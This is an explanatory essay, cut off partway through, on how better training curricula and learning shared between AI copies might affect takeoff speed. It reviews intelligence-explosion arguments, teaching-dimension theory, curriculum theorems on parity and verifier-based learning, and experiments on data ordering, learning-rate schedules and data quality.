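# Better training curricula and shared learning between AI copies: what they imply for takeoff speed

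## Takeoff speed and the two claims about faster learning

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems go from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished slow takeoffs (decades or centuries) from moderate ones (months or years) and fast ones (minutes to days), according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*. Later writers use "fast" more loosely. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) describe AI systems producing dramatically more advanced successors within months and call that incredibly fast, though it is moderate on Bostrom's scale. They worry that such rapid progress could outrun society's capacity to prepare.

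Two features of AI systems lead some people to expect a takeoff that short. One is that developers can design a curriculum for a system, choosing what it studies, in what order and at what difficulty. The other is that what one copy of a system learns can, at least in principle, be shared with all the other copies. Humans get some of the benefit of a curriculum from schools, but they can't quickly transfer years of experience from one person to another.

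### Training, weights and copies

A present-day AI model is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, and so does the output. To train a language model, developers feed it text, much of it from the internet, and have it predict each next word. A program compares the prediction with the word that actually followed, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts them all slightly in that direction. After a vast number of these corrections, the weights contain grammar, facts and some ability to reason, none of which anybody wrote in by hand. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a successful attempt shifts the weights so that similar attempts become more likely.

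Training is expensive because every correction involves the whole enormous calculation. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that training a new leading model takes about three months, and that later refinements take much less. But training produces a file, which can be copied as quickly as any other large file, and every copy starts with everything the model learned. If training costs *T* and copying the file costs *c*, then *N* trained copies cost *T* + *Nc*, whereas educating *N* people costs *N* times as much as educating one.

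A copy here means one running instance of a model. The supply of chips limits how many copies can run, but the limit is high. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all of AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten).

Copying a model does not by itself share what its copies learn. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so whatever a copy works out during a job stays in the text it is working with and is lost when the session ends unless somebody saves it. A thousand copies therefore have the same training, but they need some further mechanism to learn from each other's work.

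### Effective compute and the software intelligence explosion

Developers can improve a model by using more computing power ("compute") or by using their existing compute more efficiently. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Eth and Davidson define software broadly to include the structure of the model, the training algorithm and the techniques for obtaining good data. A better curriculum therefore counts as a software improvement, as would a method for combining what many copies have learned.

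Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency for language models doubles about every six months. They reached this rough figure by splitting the difference between two estimates. The research group Epoch estimated an eight-month doubling time for training efficiency, which excludes improvements made after the main training run. An informal estimate of about four months for the cost of running models also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. With a six-month doubling time, effective compute would grow sixteenfold in two years on unchanged chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold increase has recently produced one "GPT-sized" jump in capability, like the one from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so at that pace software alone would take about five years per jump.

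A software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed, would shorten those five years. Nobody expects the stock to stay fixed, but the assumption isolates the progress that doesn't have to wait for factories, which take years to build. Eth and Davidson describe two limits that would remain: a fixed supply of compute restricts how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation of models takes months to train. Both limits concern how much compute and time learning takes, which is why claims about faster learning matter so much to the forecast.

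### Turing's pupil and Bostrom's copies

The idea of educating a machine is older than the idea of an intelligence explosion, and it began as a way to save labour. Turing (1950) guessed that a program of about a billion binary digits would be enough for a machine to pass as human in a written conversation. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, so he suggested programming the mind of a child, which he hoped would be mostly blank paper, and then teaching it.

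As a first approximation, Turing assumed that teaching a child machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He expected the design of the machine to go faster. An experimenter could teach one machine, see how well it learned, and try another. This resembles evolution, except that an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can choose a change that will fix it. The modern claim that better curricula can make the education itself far more efficient is therefore bolder than Turing's.

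Turing also noticed a limit that still applies. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows to learn it. Turing wanted a second channel, a language for giving the machine instructions. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is limited in the same way, because a pass-or-fail verdict after an hour's work carries at most one bit of information.

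The best-known early statement of the claim about sharing is in Bostrom's book. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage, which lists five hardware and five software advantages of digital minds. One of the software advantages is duplicability. Exact copies of a program can fill all the available hardware, whereas human newborns remember nothing of what their parents learned. Memory sharing is listed separately, and Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program periodically synchronising their databases, so that every copy knows whatever any copy learned in the previous hour.

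He added the condition that direct transfer needs a standard format. Two minds that store the same knowledge in different ways can't swap files, and he did not expect the first emulations of human brains to be able to do so. Copies of one language model do share a format, but their knowledge is spread across billions of weights, with no separate record of each fact to send to another machine. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that identical copies can instead share what they learn by exchanging changes to their weights.

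A more recent version of the claim concerns experience from jobs rather than databases. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thezvi quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks that once models can learn continually from their work as people do, pooling the job experience of all the copies across the economy might cause an intelligence explosion "*even if there's no more algorithmic progress*".

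### The argument in four premises

Put together, these ideas make an argument for a fast takeoff:

1. Present AI systems learn far less efficiently than the best possible learner would.
2. Better curricula, or sharing between copies, would close much of the gap.
3. AI systems can supply both without waiting for slow inputs from outside.
4. Each gain makes the next one come sooner.

Therefore takeoff will be fast.

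Premise 1 is the least disputed. Even *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, grants that today's algorithms need a great deal of data. That doesn't establish why they need so much. The training material may be badly chosen, in which case a better curriculum would help a great deal. Or the learning algorithm may be at fault, and the model would then need just as much data under any curriculum. Premise 2 depends on which explanation is closer to the truth, and only experiments can settle that.

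Some lessons can be learned only as fast as events in the world unfold, which is a problem for premise 3. A model can practise arithmetic as fast as its chips allow because a program can check the answers, but a model learning to run a clinical trial has to wait for the patients. Forethought considers one version of this objection, which is that training would require millions of recorded examples of people doing each job, and that these could take years or decades to collect. Its report concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Even if that is right, "without slow outside inputs" is too strong, and the premise needs weakening to something like "without being held up for long".

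### Three different gains

"Learning faster" is ambiguous, and the argument can slide from one meaning to another without anyone noticing.

Faster learning can mean learning the same thing from less data or with less compute. For example, Eth and Davidson report an OpenAI finding that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Because the standard was fixed, the finding does not show whether any system became better at recognising images.

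Faster learning can also mean learning in less calendar time. Suppose a thousand copies each work for an hour and then pool everything they learned. They gain up to a thousand hours of experience in one hour, as Bostrom describes. But they don't need any less experience to learn the same amount, and they probably waste some, since many of them will have learned the same thing. They also use a thousand times as many chips as one copy would. Conversely, a curriculum that halves the number of examples saves no time if each example comes from a slow experiment, or if finding the curriculum took longer than the training it replaced.

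The second claim is that the learner reaches a higher final level. A good teacher may bring a pupil to the usual standard early, or to a standard that no amount of unguided study would have reached. Eth and Davidson draw a similar line between efficiency improvements and capability improvements, and add that developers can often turn one into the other by using the saved compute to train a larger model. Often, though, developers use the savings to lower prices, as they mostly did in the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The conversion also fails if a model has already learned everything its training tasks contain, because more efficient practice on the same tasks won't take it any further.

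Takeoff concerns how capable AI eventually becomes and how much calendar time that takes. Most experiments measure reductions in data or compute because those are easy to measure. A result such as "the same accuracy from half the examples" therefore needs at least one more inference before it bears on takeoff.

### Accepting three premises and rejecting the fourth

Someone can believe that current AI systems learn poorly, that better curricula and sharing would improve them greatly, and that AI could provide both, yet still deny that progress would accelerate. Davidson and colleagues define acceleration strictly, as each increment of capability arriving faster than the last. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a GPT-sized jump takes 24 months and takeoff consists of four such jumps.

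| Months needed for each jump | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 96 |
| A single tenfold gain in efficiency | 16 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 88 |
| Progress becomes three times faster, permanently | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Each jump takes half as long as the one before | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 45 |

A jump is a thousandfold gain, or three factors of ten, so a tenfold gain brings the schedule forward by a third of one jump and then has no further effect. Only the bottom row, where progress accelerates, satisfies premise 4. Yet the steady threefold speed-up completes four jumps sooner, and acceleration doesn't overtake it until the sixth. Davidson and colleagues say in a footnote that replacing human researchers with AI could make progress much faster without making it accelerate any further. Premise 4 is therefore not strictly necessary for a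 fast takeoff, provided that the initial speed-up is big enough and lasts.

Premises 1 to 3 don't establish a lasting speed-up either. They describe a gap and a way to close it, and the gains end once it closes. For a lasting speed-up, the gains have to feed back into research. They might do so, because if models learn from a tenth of the compute, the same chips can support ten times as many experiments, and those experiments may turn up the next improvement. Whether this keeps going depends on returns to software research, usually written *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. Davidson and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion seriously, cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and give about even odds that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself.

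Turing had already raised the question in another form. He suggested that most minds are like a pile of uranium below critical size, because each idea put in produces, on average, less than one idea in return. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical, producing more than one. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the same comparison and defines *k* as the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If *k* is 0.5, one gain leads to half a gain, then a quarter, and the total never passes 2. If *k* is 0.9, the total approaches 10, which would be well worth having, but the process still dies out. Even a constant *k* a little above 1 produces only steady exponential growth, with each doubling taking as long as the last.

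Yudkowsky, who defends the possibility of a very fast takeoff, also considers whether sharing knowledge is a threshold that can be crossed only once. Humans crossed it with speech and writing, and chimpanzees did not. If most of the benefit came from crossing, AI copies that share perfectly would gain little more. He replies that people may be 1% of the way over the threshold, with thousands of "mutually telepathic Einsteins" on the far side. But he grants that the first 1% might matter more than the other 99%, so that a thousand perfect sharers would still lose to a hundred million poor ones. He concludes that every improvement is one-time in a sense, since nobody invents the steam engine twice, and that there is no good reason to expect improvements to run out at the human level. This is a fair reason to expect more thresholds, but it doesn't show that they will come at shorter and shorter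 intervals, which premise 4 requires.

The effect of better curricula and shared learning on takeoff speed also depends on when developers adopt them. If they help weaker systems, developers will use them as soon as they can, and much of the gain will be part of the trend before takeoff begins. This could follow the pattern of AI systems reading the internet. Bostrom thought that a newly human-level AI might leap ahead by reading all of it. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked why a system would reach human level without having read it already, and language models have since supported that objection, because reading the internet was an early step in their development.

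Within premise 4, improvements can come sooner either because each round of AI building better AI achieves more or because each round is shorter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of a round the generation time. It proves that if generation time has a minimum above zero, however small, capability cannot become infinite by any finite date, no matter how fast the gain per round increases. Capability can still grow faster than any exponential, so a minimum doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. But it does make the three-month length of a training run important. A better curriculum would mostly increase what a round achieves, though it might also shorten training. Sharing between working copies could matter more to the length of a round if it let a model improve between big training runs.

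## What a curriculum is and how much a teacher can save

Premise 2 depends partly on how much a better curriculum can save. Theorists have worked this out for some simple cases. The saving can be enormous, but it depends on what the teacher already knows.

People use "curriculum design" for at least four activities:

- Ordering a fixed set of material. A school does this when it takes a book of sums and sets the one-digit sums before the three-digit ones, without adding or dropping any.
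- Selecting or weighting material. A geologist with five hundred rocks in a storeroom shows students the twenty that best bring out the differences between rock types.
- Creating new material. Someone training a program to sort documents writes a new document that falls only just on one side of the line between two categories.
- Letting the learner choose. The program picks out the documents it can't confidently place and asks a person to label those.

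These activities save different things. Reordering a book of sums may reduce the practice a pupil needs, but not the number of sums somebody has to write. Letting a program choose which documents a person labels saves the labeller time, but somebody still has to collect the documents.

### Learning a cutoff

Suppose a program has to learn a cutoff between 0 and 1. Numbers at or above the cutoff count as positive, and numbers below it count as negative. The program may misclassify at most 0.1% of numbers.

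In the first case, the program gets random numbers with correct labels and uses the lowest positive example as its cutoff. It will be wrong only about numbers between the true cutoff and that example. It meets the target if at least one example lands in the stretch of length 0.001 just above the true cutoff. A random example misses that stretch with probability 0.999, so *n* examples all miss it with probability 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of success, 0.999ⁿ must be at most 0.05, which takes about 3,000 examples.

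If the program can choose its own questions, it asks about 0.5, then about the middle of whichever half contains the cutoff, and so on. Each answer halves the range where the cutoff could be, so ten answers narrow it to 1/1,024. A teacher who knows the cutoff needs only two examples, a negative just below it and a positive just above it, no more than 0.001 apart.

| Share of numbers the program may get wrong | Random examples (95% confidence) | Questions the program chooses | Examples a teacher picks |
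|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 14 | 2 |

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to introduce machine teaching, the study of how to design the best training data for a learner when the teacher already knows the target. It treats teaching as a coding problem, in which the teacher encodes the target as a set of examples and the learning algorithm decodes it. This explains how two examples can be enough. Their yes-or-no labels carry at most two bits of information, and stating a cutoff to the nearest thousandth takes about ten, but the positions of the examples supply the rest. For example, a negative at 0.2995 and a positive at 0.3005 show that the cutoff is 0.3 to the nearest thousandth.

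A teacher who knows the answer may still need examples to convey it. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist, who has to pick rock samples because she can't put her knowledge directly into a student's head. AI developers often can transfer knowledge directly, by copying a model's weights. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) assumes that the teacher can show examples but can't hand over the answer. For AI, then, teaching by example matters most when developers can't copy the knowledge, such as when it is in a person's head or in a model with a different design.

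### Teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, gave the general measure of how few examples a teacher can use. Let *C* be the collection of rules that the learner considers possible. A teaching sequence for a rule *c* is a list of labelled examples that fits *c* and no other rule in *C*. The teaching dimension of *C* is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

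TD(*C*) = max over *c* in *C* of (min length of a teaching sequence for *c*)

To prevent cheating, Goldman and Kearns require the sequence to work for any learner whose conclusion fits the examples. Otherwise, a teacher and a learner could agree beforehand that showing the seventeenth example means "rule 17", and every lesson would need only one example. This requirement is also why teaching the cutoff takes two examples. A learner that sets the cutoff at its lowest positive example needs only the positive one, but other learners might guess lower, so the teacher must also show a negative one.

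The saving can be large for the kind of rule that people write down. Suppose a loan rule requires three particular facts out of a thousand on a form. For a rule that requires *r* particular features out of *n*, *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the teaching dimension, from Goldman and Kearns, as the smaller of *r* + 2 and *n* + 1, which is five examples here. The teacher shows two approved applications that differ in every irrelevant respect and three rejected ones that each lack a different required fact.

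But even the best teacher needs many examples to teach some rules. Suppose a bridge has a thousand planks, of which at most one is rotten. The teacher can teach that plank 412 is rotten by showing that plank. To teach that none is rotten, the teacher has to show all thousand, because each sound plank rules out only one alternative. Goldman and Kearns use a class of rules with this structure to show that the teaching dimension can be as high as the number of rules minus one, and that removing a single rule can bring it down to one.

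A learner that knows its teacher is helpful can do better, since it can treat a lesson that shows no rotten plank as evidence that there isn't one. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu, 2026) uses a looser definition of teaching that permits such inferences but still excludes secret codes. It proves that, for finite collections of rules, the number of examples needed never exceeds the VC dimension, a standard measure of how much random data a learner needs. The bridge problem has a VC dimension of one, so under this definition it needs at most one example.

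Applying any of this to a language model is much harder. Goldman and Kearns showed that finding the shortest lesson is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem, which no known fast method always solves. The teacher may also need to know exactly how the student learns. For example, the standard way to fit a straight line through the origin can find the slope from one point on the line. A common variant, ridge regression, shrinks its estimate towards zero, so Zhu and colleagues' teacher has to show a point just far enough off the line to cancel the shrinkage. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) works out the numbers for ridge regression and two other simple methods, because the original theory does not cover learners that pick one answer by optimisation. Language models can also draw faulty conclusions from the examples in a prompt, so *Teaching and Learning under Deductive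 Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) requires only that a lesson make an approximately correct conclusion very likely.

### Coins and parity

The theory of teaching dimension ignores computation by assuming that a learner can instantly see which rules fit the examples. Neural networks, including language models, instead learn by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to their weights. Theorists have used parity functions to show that the order of examples can matter a great deal for this kind of learner.

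A hundred coins lie in a row, and twenty of them form a secret set. The row's label is "even" if an even number of the secret coins show tails, and "odd" otherwise. If heads count as +1 and tails as −1, the label is the product of the secret coins' values, with +1 meaning "even" and −1 meaning "odd". The network is trained on labeled rows and must learn to predict the label of a new row.

When the coins are fair, gradient descent gets almost no guidance. A guess that includes nineteen of the twenty secret coins and no others agrees with the labels half the time, the same as a guess that includes none of them. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets, and nothing indicates that one wrong set is closer than another. If gradient descent can measure its errors only to limited precision, the computation it needs for *d* coins with *k* of them secret grows at least as fast as *d* raised to a power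 proportional to *k*.

In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) start the training with biased coins instead. Suppose each coin shows heads 39 times in 40. The label is then "even" about 69% of the time when a given secret coin shows heads and about 31% of the time when it shows tails. For a coin outside the set, the figure is about 68% either way. Each secret coin is now correlated with the label on its own, so the network can find them. After this stage, the network still does no better than chance on fair coins, because it has hardly ever seen a row with fifty tails. The second stage therefore uses fair coins.

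Cornacchia and Mossel proved that with this two-stage schedule, the computation grows only as a fixed power of *d*, however many coins are secret. Their bound is still large, at about *d*¹⁹ for a common way of measuring errors and about *d*³*k*⁸ for an unusual one that makes the proof easier. In an experiment with twenty secret coins out of a hundred, a small network learned the function in 16,000 epochs (rounds of training) with the schedule, but still did no better than chance after 25,000 without it.

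The proof assumes a network with two layers, trained one layer at a time from a convenient starting point. It also assumes the developer can get as many labeled rows as they want, with any bias. The scheduled network therefore trains on different data from the unscheduled one, so its advantage could come from the data rather than the order.

*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) removed that difference by giving both networks the same dataset. A few of its rows are easy, meaning they have unusually few tails, and the scheduled network trains on those first. If fewer than one row in *d*⁴ is easy, where *d* is the number of coins, and the secret set has some fixed size of at least six, the scheduled network needs roughly *d* training steps and the unscheduled one at least roughly *d*². With a hundred coins, that is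 100 steps against at least 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Sorting the rows adds little time. In the experiments, sorting ten million rows took less than a second.

The theorem is about the number of training steps. It requires a huge dataset, because the network needs plenty of easy rows and, with a hundred coins, only one row in 100 million is easy. In experiments under milder conditions, with five secret coins, Abbe and colleagues found that the schedule could also reduce the amount of data needed, most of all when 1% of the rows were easy. When half the rows were easy, the schedule slowed training. It also hardly helped with some functions that combine two parities.

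A schedule can fail completely if the easy cases follow a different rule from the hard ones. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed functions that depend on one set of coins when few show heads and on another set when many do. They proved that any schedule with a fixed number of stages fails on some function of this kind. They conjecture that a gradual shift from biased to fair coins would work.

Gaussian elimination, a routine method for solving simultaneous equations, is a much simpler way to solve the coin problem. It finds the secret set from about as many rows as there are coins, without a curriculum. Premise 1 left open whether the material or the learning algorithm is to blame for slow learning. In the coin problem, both are, because the curriculum makes up for a weakness of gradient descent that a better algorithm doesn't have. If the same is true of language models, a forecast that multiplies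 the gain from better curricula by the gain from better algorithms would count some of the gain twice.

### Passing knowledge on and discovering it

The teacher in the cutoff example needed only two examples because somebody had already found the cutoff. If nobody had, the teacher would have needed about ten questions to find it, just like the program. Teaching saves effort when there are many pupils. A thousand programs working separately would ask about 10,000 questions. If one discoverer found the cutoff and each of the thousand programs then learned it from two examples, the total would be about 2,010 questions and examples. But no lesson can begin until the discoverer has finished, and the theory of teaching dimension puts no limit on how long that takes.

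The parity schedules require less knowledge from the teacher. Anyone can count tails and put the rows with few tails first without knowing which coins are secret, but the teacher still needs correct labels. If each row is an experiment and its label is the result, a good schedule could help a network discover a rule that nobody knows. But the theorems cover only training steps and computation, not the time the experiments take.

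Other curricula rely more on the teacher's knowledge. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) considers a task in which a model must apply *k* reshufflings of *N* objects in succession. A broad class of efficient learners, if given only the final results, needs a number of examples that grows like *N* raised to a power proportional to *k*. A number polynomial in *N* and *k* is enough when the curriculum gives the results of one step, then two, then four and so on. The teacher must already be able to do the shorter calculations to supply those intermediate results.

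Whether this limit matters to takeoff depends on what the AI has to learn. A new model trained from scratch spends most of its training on things that some person or earlier model already knows, and better teaching could in principle greatly reduce the training needed to learn them. Going far beyond human ability also requires knowledge that nobody has yet, so there are no ready-made lessons for it.

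### A teacher who can check answers but not produce them

A teacher who couldn't have found the right answer may still be able to recognise it. A program that checks mathematical proofs is one such teacher, and a set of tests for computer code is another. Researchers call this kind of procedure a verifier.

A verifier alone can be of little help. If the line from 0 to 1 is divided into a thousand slots, one of which contains the cutoff, an answer of "higher" or "lower" eliminates half the remaining slots, so the search takes about ten checks. An answer of "wrong" eliminates only one slot, so the search may take 999. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) states more generally that if the learner has no related tasks to draw on, *n* checks are exactly as useful as a list of *n* + 1 guesses, the last of which needs no check. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025)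 proves that if nothing can check partly finished answers, producing an acceptable string of *D* bits can take at least 2^(*D*−1) queries to a model on average, or about 560 trillion queries for fifty bits.

The results are better if the learner starts with some ability. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang et al., 2026) studies a learner that uses a verifier to decide which problems to work on. In the paper's first setting, an expert writes out perfect solutions on request. In each round, the learner requests solutions only to problems it still gets wrong, which removes a constant fraction of the remaining errors. To reach an error rate of ε, it needs a number of solutions roughly proportional to log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε for a learner that requests a solution to every problem. At 0.1% error, those factors are about 7 and 1,000. The learner still needs as many problems,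 so the saving is in the expert's time.

In the next setting there is no expert, so the learner has only the verifier and a starting model that sometimes writes a correct solution. The number of attempts it needs depends on the model's coverage, *C*, which is roughly a million if the model succeeds once in a million attempts. Without a curriculum, the number of attempts grows like *C*/ε. If the learner chooses which problems to practise on, it grows like *C* + 1/ε. With *C* at a million and ε at 0.001, choosing problems cuts the number of attempts from a billion to about a million, again ignoring common factors. The learner still needs about a million attempts to get started, because no choice among the given problems lets it skip the wait for its first successes.

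A learner that makes its own easier problems can reduce even the work needed to start learning. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies calculations that apply the same unknown rule at every step. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will then complete ten steps correctly about 35% of the time, but a hundred steps only about once in 38,000 attempts. The paper's method trains the model on short stretches and joins these into longer ones, so the model needs a reasonable chance of success only on the short stretches. The proof requires that the calculation has no randomness and that the current state contains everything that matters for the next step. A long sum meets both conditions, but many real problems don't.

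Easy problems can be essential even when the learner doesn't invent them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a very simple language model that has to follow a chain of links to its end, with a second chain as a distraction. The model is rewarded only for finishing at the correct end. If it starts far from the end, it will almost certainly jump between the chains on the way and is then about equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward hardly depends on whether any particular step was good. If it starts near the end, good steps usually lead straight to the reward. Learning time grows roughly with the square of the chain's length when the training includes enough short problems, but when every problem is long, the model barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the length. The proof assumes the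 model begins with a slight preference for stepping forwards. Results from an experiment with a real language model on arithmetic problems fitted the theory, with 96.2% accuracy on the hardest problems after training on mixed difficulties and 52.9% after training on only the hardest.

The developer may not even need to put the problems in order. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, showed in a theoretical model that training on a mixture of difficulties can produce an easy-to-hard progression on its own, because easy problems become learnable first and learning them makes slightly harder ones learnable. This works well if the difficulties are closely spaced, but a large gap between levels leads to a long plateau.

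So a verifier can replace a teacher who knows the answers if a series of problems leads from ones the learner can sometimes solve to ones it can't, with no large jumps in difficulty and the same method working throughout. Arithmetic has many such series. Mathematicians working on an open conjecture usually have easier cases to practise on too, but they can't tell beforehand whether the method that settles those cases will also settle the conjecture.

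## What ordering and selecting training data has gained

In experiments on real networks, reordering the training data has usually helped far less than the theorems about parity might suggest. Choosing better data has helped much more.

### Easy examples first

In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) trained a small network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. They also made an easy set of pictures, containing only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Training could last up to 256 epochs, and the network did best when it spent the first 128 on the easy set. The gain might have come from the extra pictures, so they trained another network on both sets mixed together. It made significantly more errors, which suggests that the order itself helped.

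Their second test used an early language model that ranked 20,000 words by how well each would complete a five-word stretch of Wikipedia. The curriculum began with stretches containing only the 5,000 most common words and added 5,000 more words with each further pass through the text. The average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it, a small but statistically significant improvement.

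A much larger test was less encouraging. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image-recognition networks for *When Do Curricula Work?*. They scored each image's difficulty by how consistently other networks classified it correctly. Each curriculum started with part of the data and added the rest on one of 180 schedules, with the easiest images first, the hardest first, or in random order. No curriculum did significantly better than ordinary training given a similar number of tries, and easiest-first did no better than random. Many of the 540 combinations did beat the average ordinary run, but the best of several hundred runs will usually beat the average one by luck.

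Curricula did help when training was short. With 1,760 steps instead of 17,600, networks that started with easy images were more accurate, and with 352 steps their advantage was larger. Ordinary training reaches the same accuracy if it runs long enough, so curricula save compute but don't raise final accuracy.

Curricula also helped when many labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues shuffled between 20% and 80% of the labels, and easiest-first training won by a wide margin every time. At 20% and 60%, though, the best schedules in effect never used the mislabelled images, so the gain there came from selecting data, even though the experiment was about ordering it.

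Curricula have had mixed results in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, although language models ought to be good candidates for them. The training text is messy, and there is usually too much of it to go through many times. According to *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), some studies find gains for the same compute, and others find that the gains become negligible in larger models.

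Some of the biggest gains come from models trained on little text. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) orders texts by their estimated influence on the model. This beat random order by up to 12.42 percentage points for one type of model and 4.62 for another, but those figures are the best of several settings. *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (2025) found no overall benefit from adding simply written text to the training data. Putting the simple text before everyday text helped, and the reverse order did harm. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained over 200 models on up to 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They recommend easy-to-hard ordering as a warm-up.

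### How the learning rate can waste the best text

Part of the reason for the mixed results is the learning rate, a setting that controls how far each correction moves the weights.

The training program computes each correction to the weights from a small batch of text. Part of the correction is a real improvement, which most other batches would also produce, and the rest is noise from the peculiarities of that batch. Early in training the noise hardly matters, because a big step in roughly the right direction still helps. Later, when the weights are close to a good setting, big steps keep overshooting it at random. Developers therefore lower the learning rate as training goes on, often almost to zero, so that the weights can settle.

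Lowering the learning rate shrinks the real improvement along with the noise. Developers might save their best text for the end so that no later text can overwrite what the model learned from it, but by then the weights can barely move. If the learning rate falls linearly from its peak to zero, the last tenth of the text gets only 1% of the total learning rate summed over all steps, compared with 10% if the rate is constant.

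Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, measured this effect in a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 30 billion tokens. They sorted the text from worst to best by an automatic quality score. With a constant learning rate, training on the sorted text made the model clearly better at predicting high-quality text it had not trained on. Most of this advantage disappeared when the learning rate fell to 1/300 of its peak, as it might in ordinary training.

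They then tried removing the noise another way, by keeping the learning rate constant and averaging the weights from six points late in training. If the weights keep overshooting a good setting on different sides, their average should be close to it. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

| Learning rate | Random order | Best text last |
|---|---|---|
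| Falls gradually throughout | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Stays constant, then falls quickly | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Stays constant, with averaged weights | 49.94 | 50.95 |

The best sorted run beat the best unsorted one by only 0.4 points. In a second setting, where good text was scarce and arrived in a separate final stage, the gain was 1.2 points. The largest reported gain, 1.64 points over random order with the standard schedule, came from combining averaging with a milder fall in the learning rate, to about a third of its peak. With differences this small, picking the best of many runs could mislead, as it did in the image experiments. However, Luo and colleagues also searched for the best final learning rate for unsorted text, and sorted text still did better. Both orders used the same text and nearly the same compute, so the gain is slightly better final performance for a fixed budget.

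Later experiments support the explanation. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes more than 250 runs that added a fixed amount of specialised text, mostly mathematics, to a model's training on web pages. Adding the mathematics early and mixing it with web text worked better if the learning rate fell throughout this stage, while saving all of it for the end worked better if the rate stayed constant. The best results came from keeping the learning rate high when the mathematics was added and lowering it only in the last 10% to 40% of the remaining training. This held in all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing.

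The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller test, in which the developers increased the share of carefully chosen text in the last tenth of training. This gave the best score of the four runs when the learning rate fell late and rapidly, but a slightly lower score than leaving the mix alone when the rate fell gradually.

The best position for high-quality text may also be somewhat before the end of training. *Straight to Zero* (2025) tested finished models on their own training text and found that, when the learning rate had fallen in a straight line to zero, they were best at predicting text from slightly before the final stretch. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) uses this test to choose where to place high-quality text. Its experiments put the same high-quality text into different tenths of the training run, and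 the best tenth was the one where the test gave the lowest error.

Many earlier experiments therefore used a curriculum with a learning rate suited to random order, so their disappointing results are weaker evidence against curricula than they seemed. But even with the learning rate corrected, Luo and colleagues found gains of only one or two points.

### Filtering and mixing

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, gives the clearest comparison between better data and better models. It uses one published recipe for building a language model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. It compares models trained on combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per run, on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, reaching the same score took 12.0 times less compute with the 2025 text than with the 2019 text,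 and 3.7 times less with the 2025 recipe than with the 2019 recipe.

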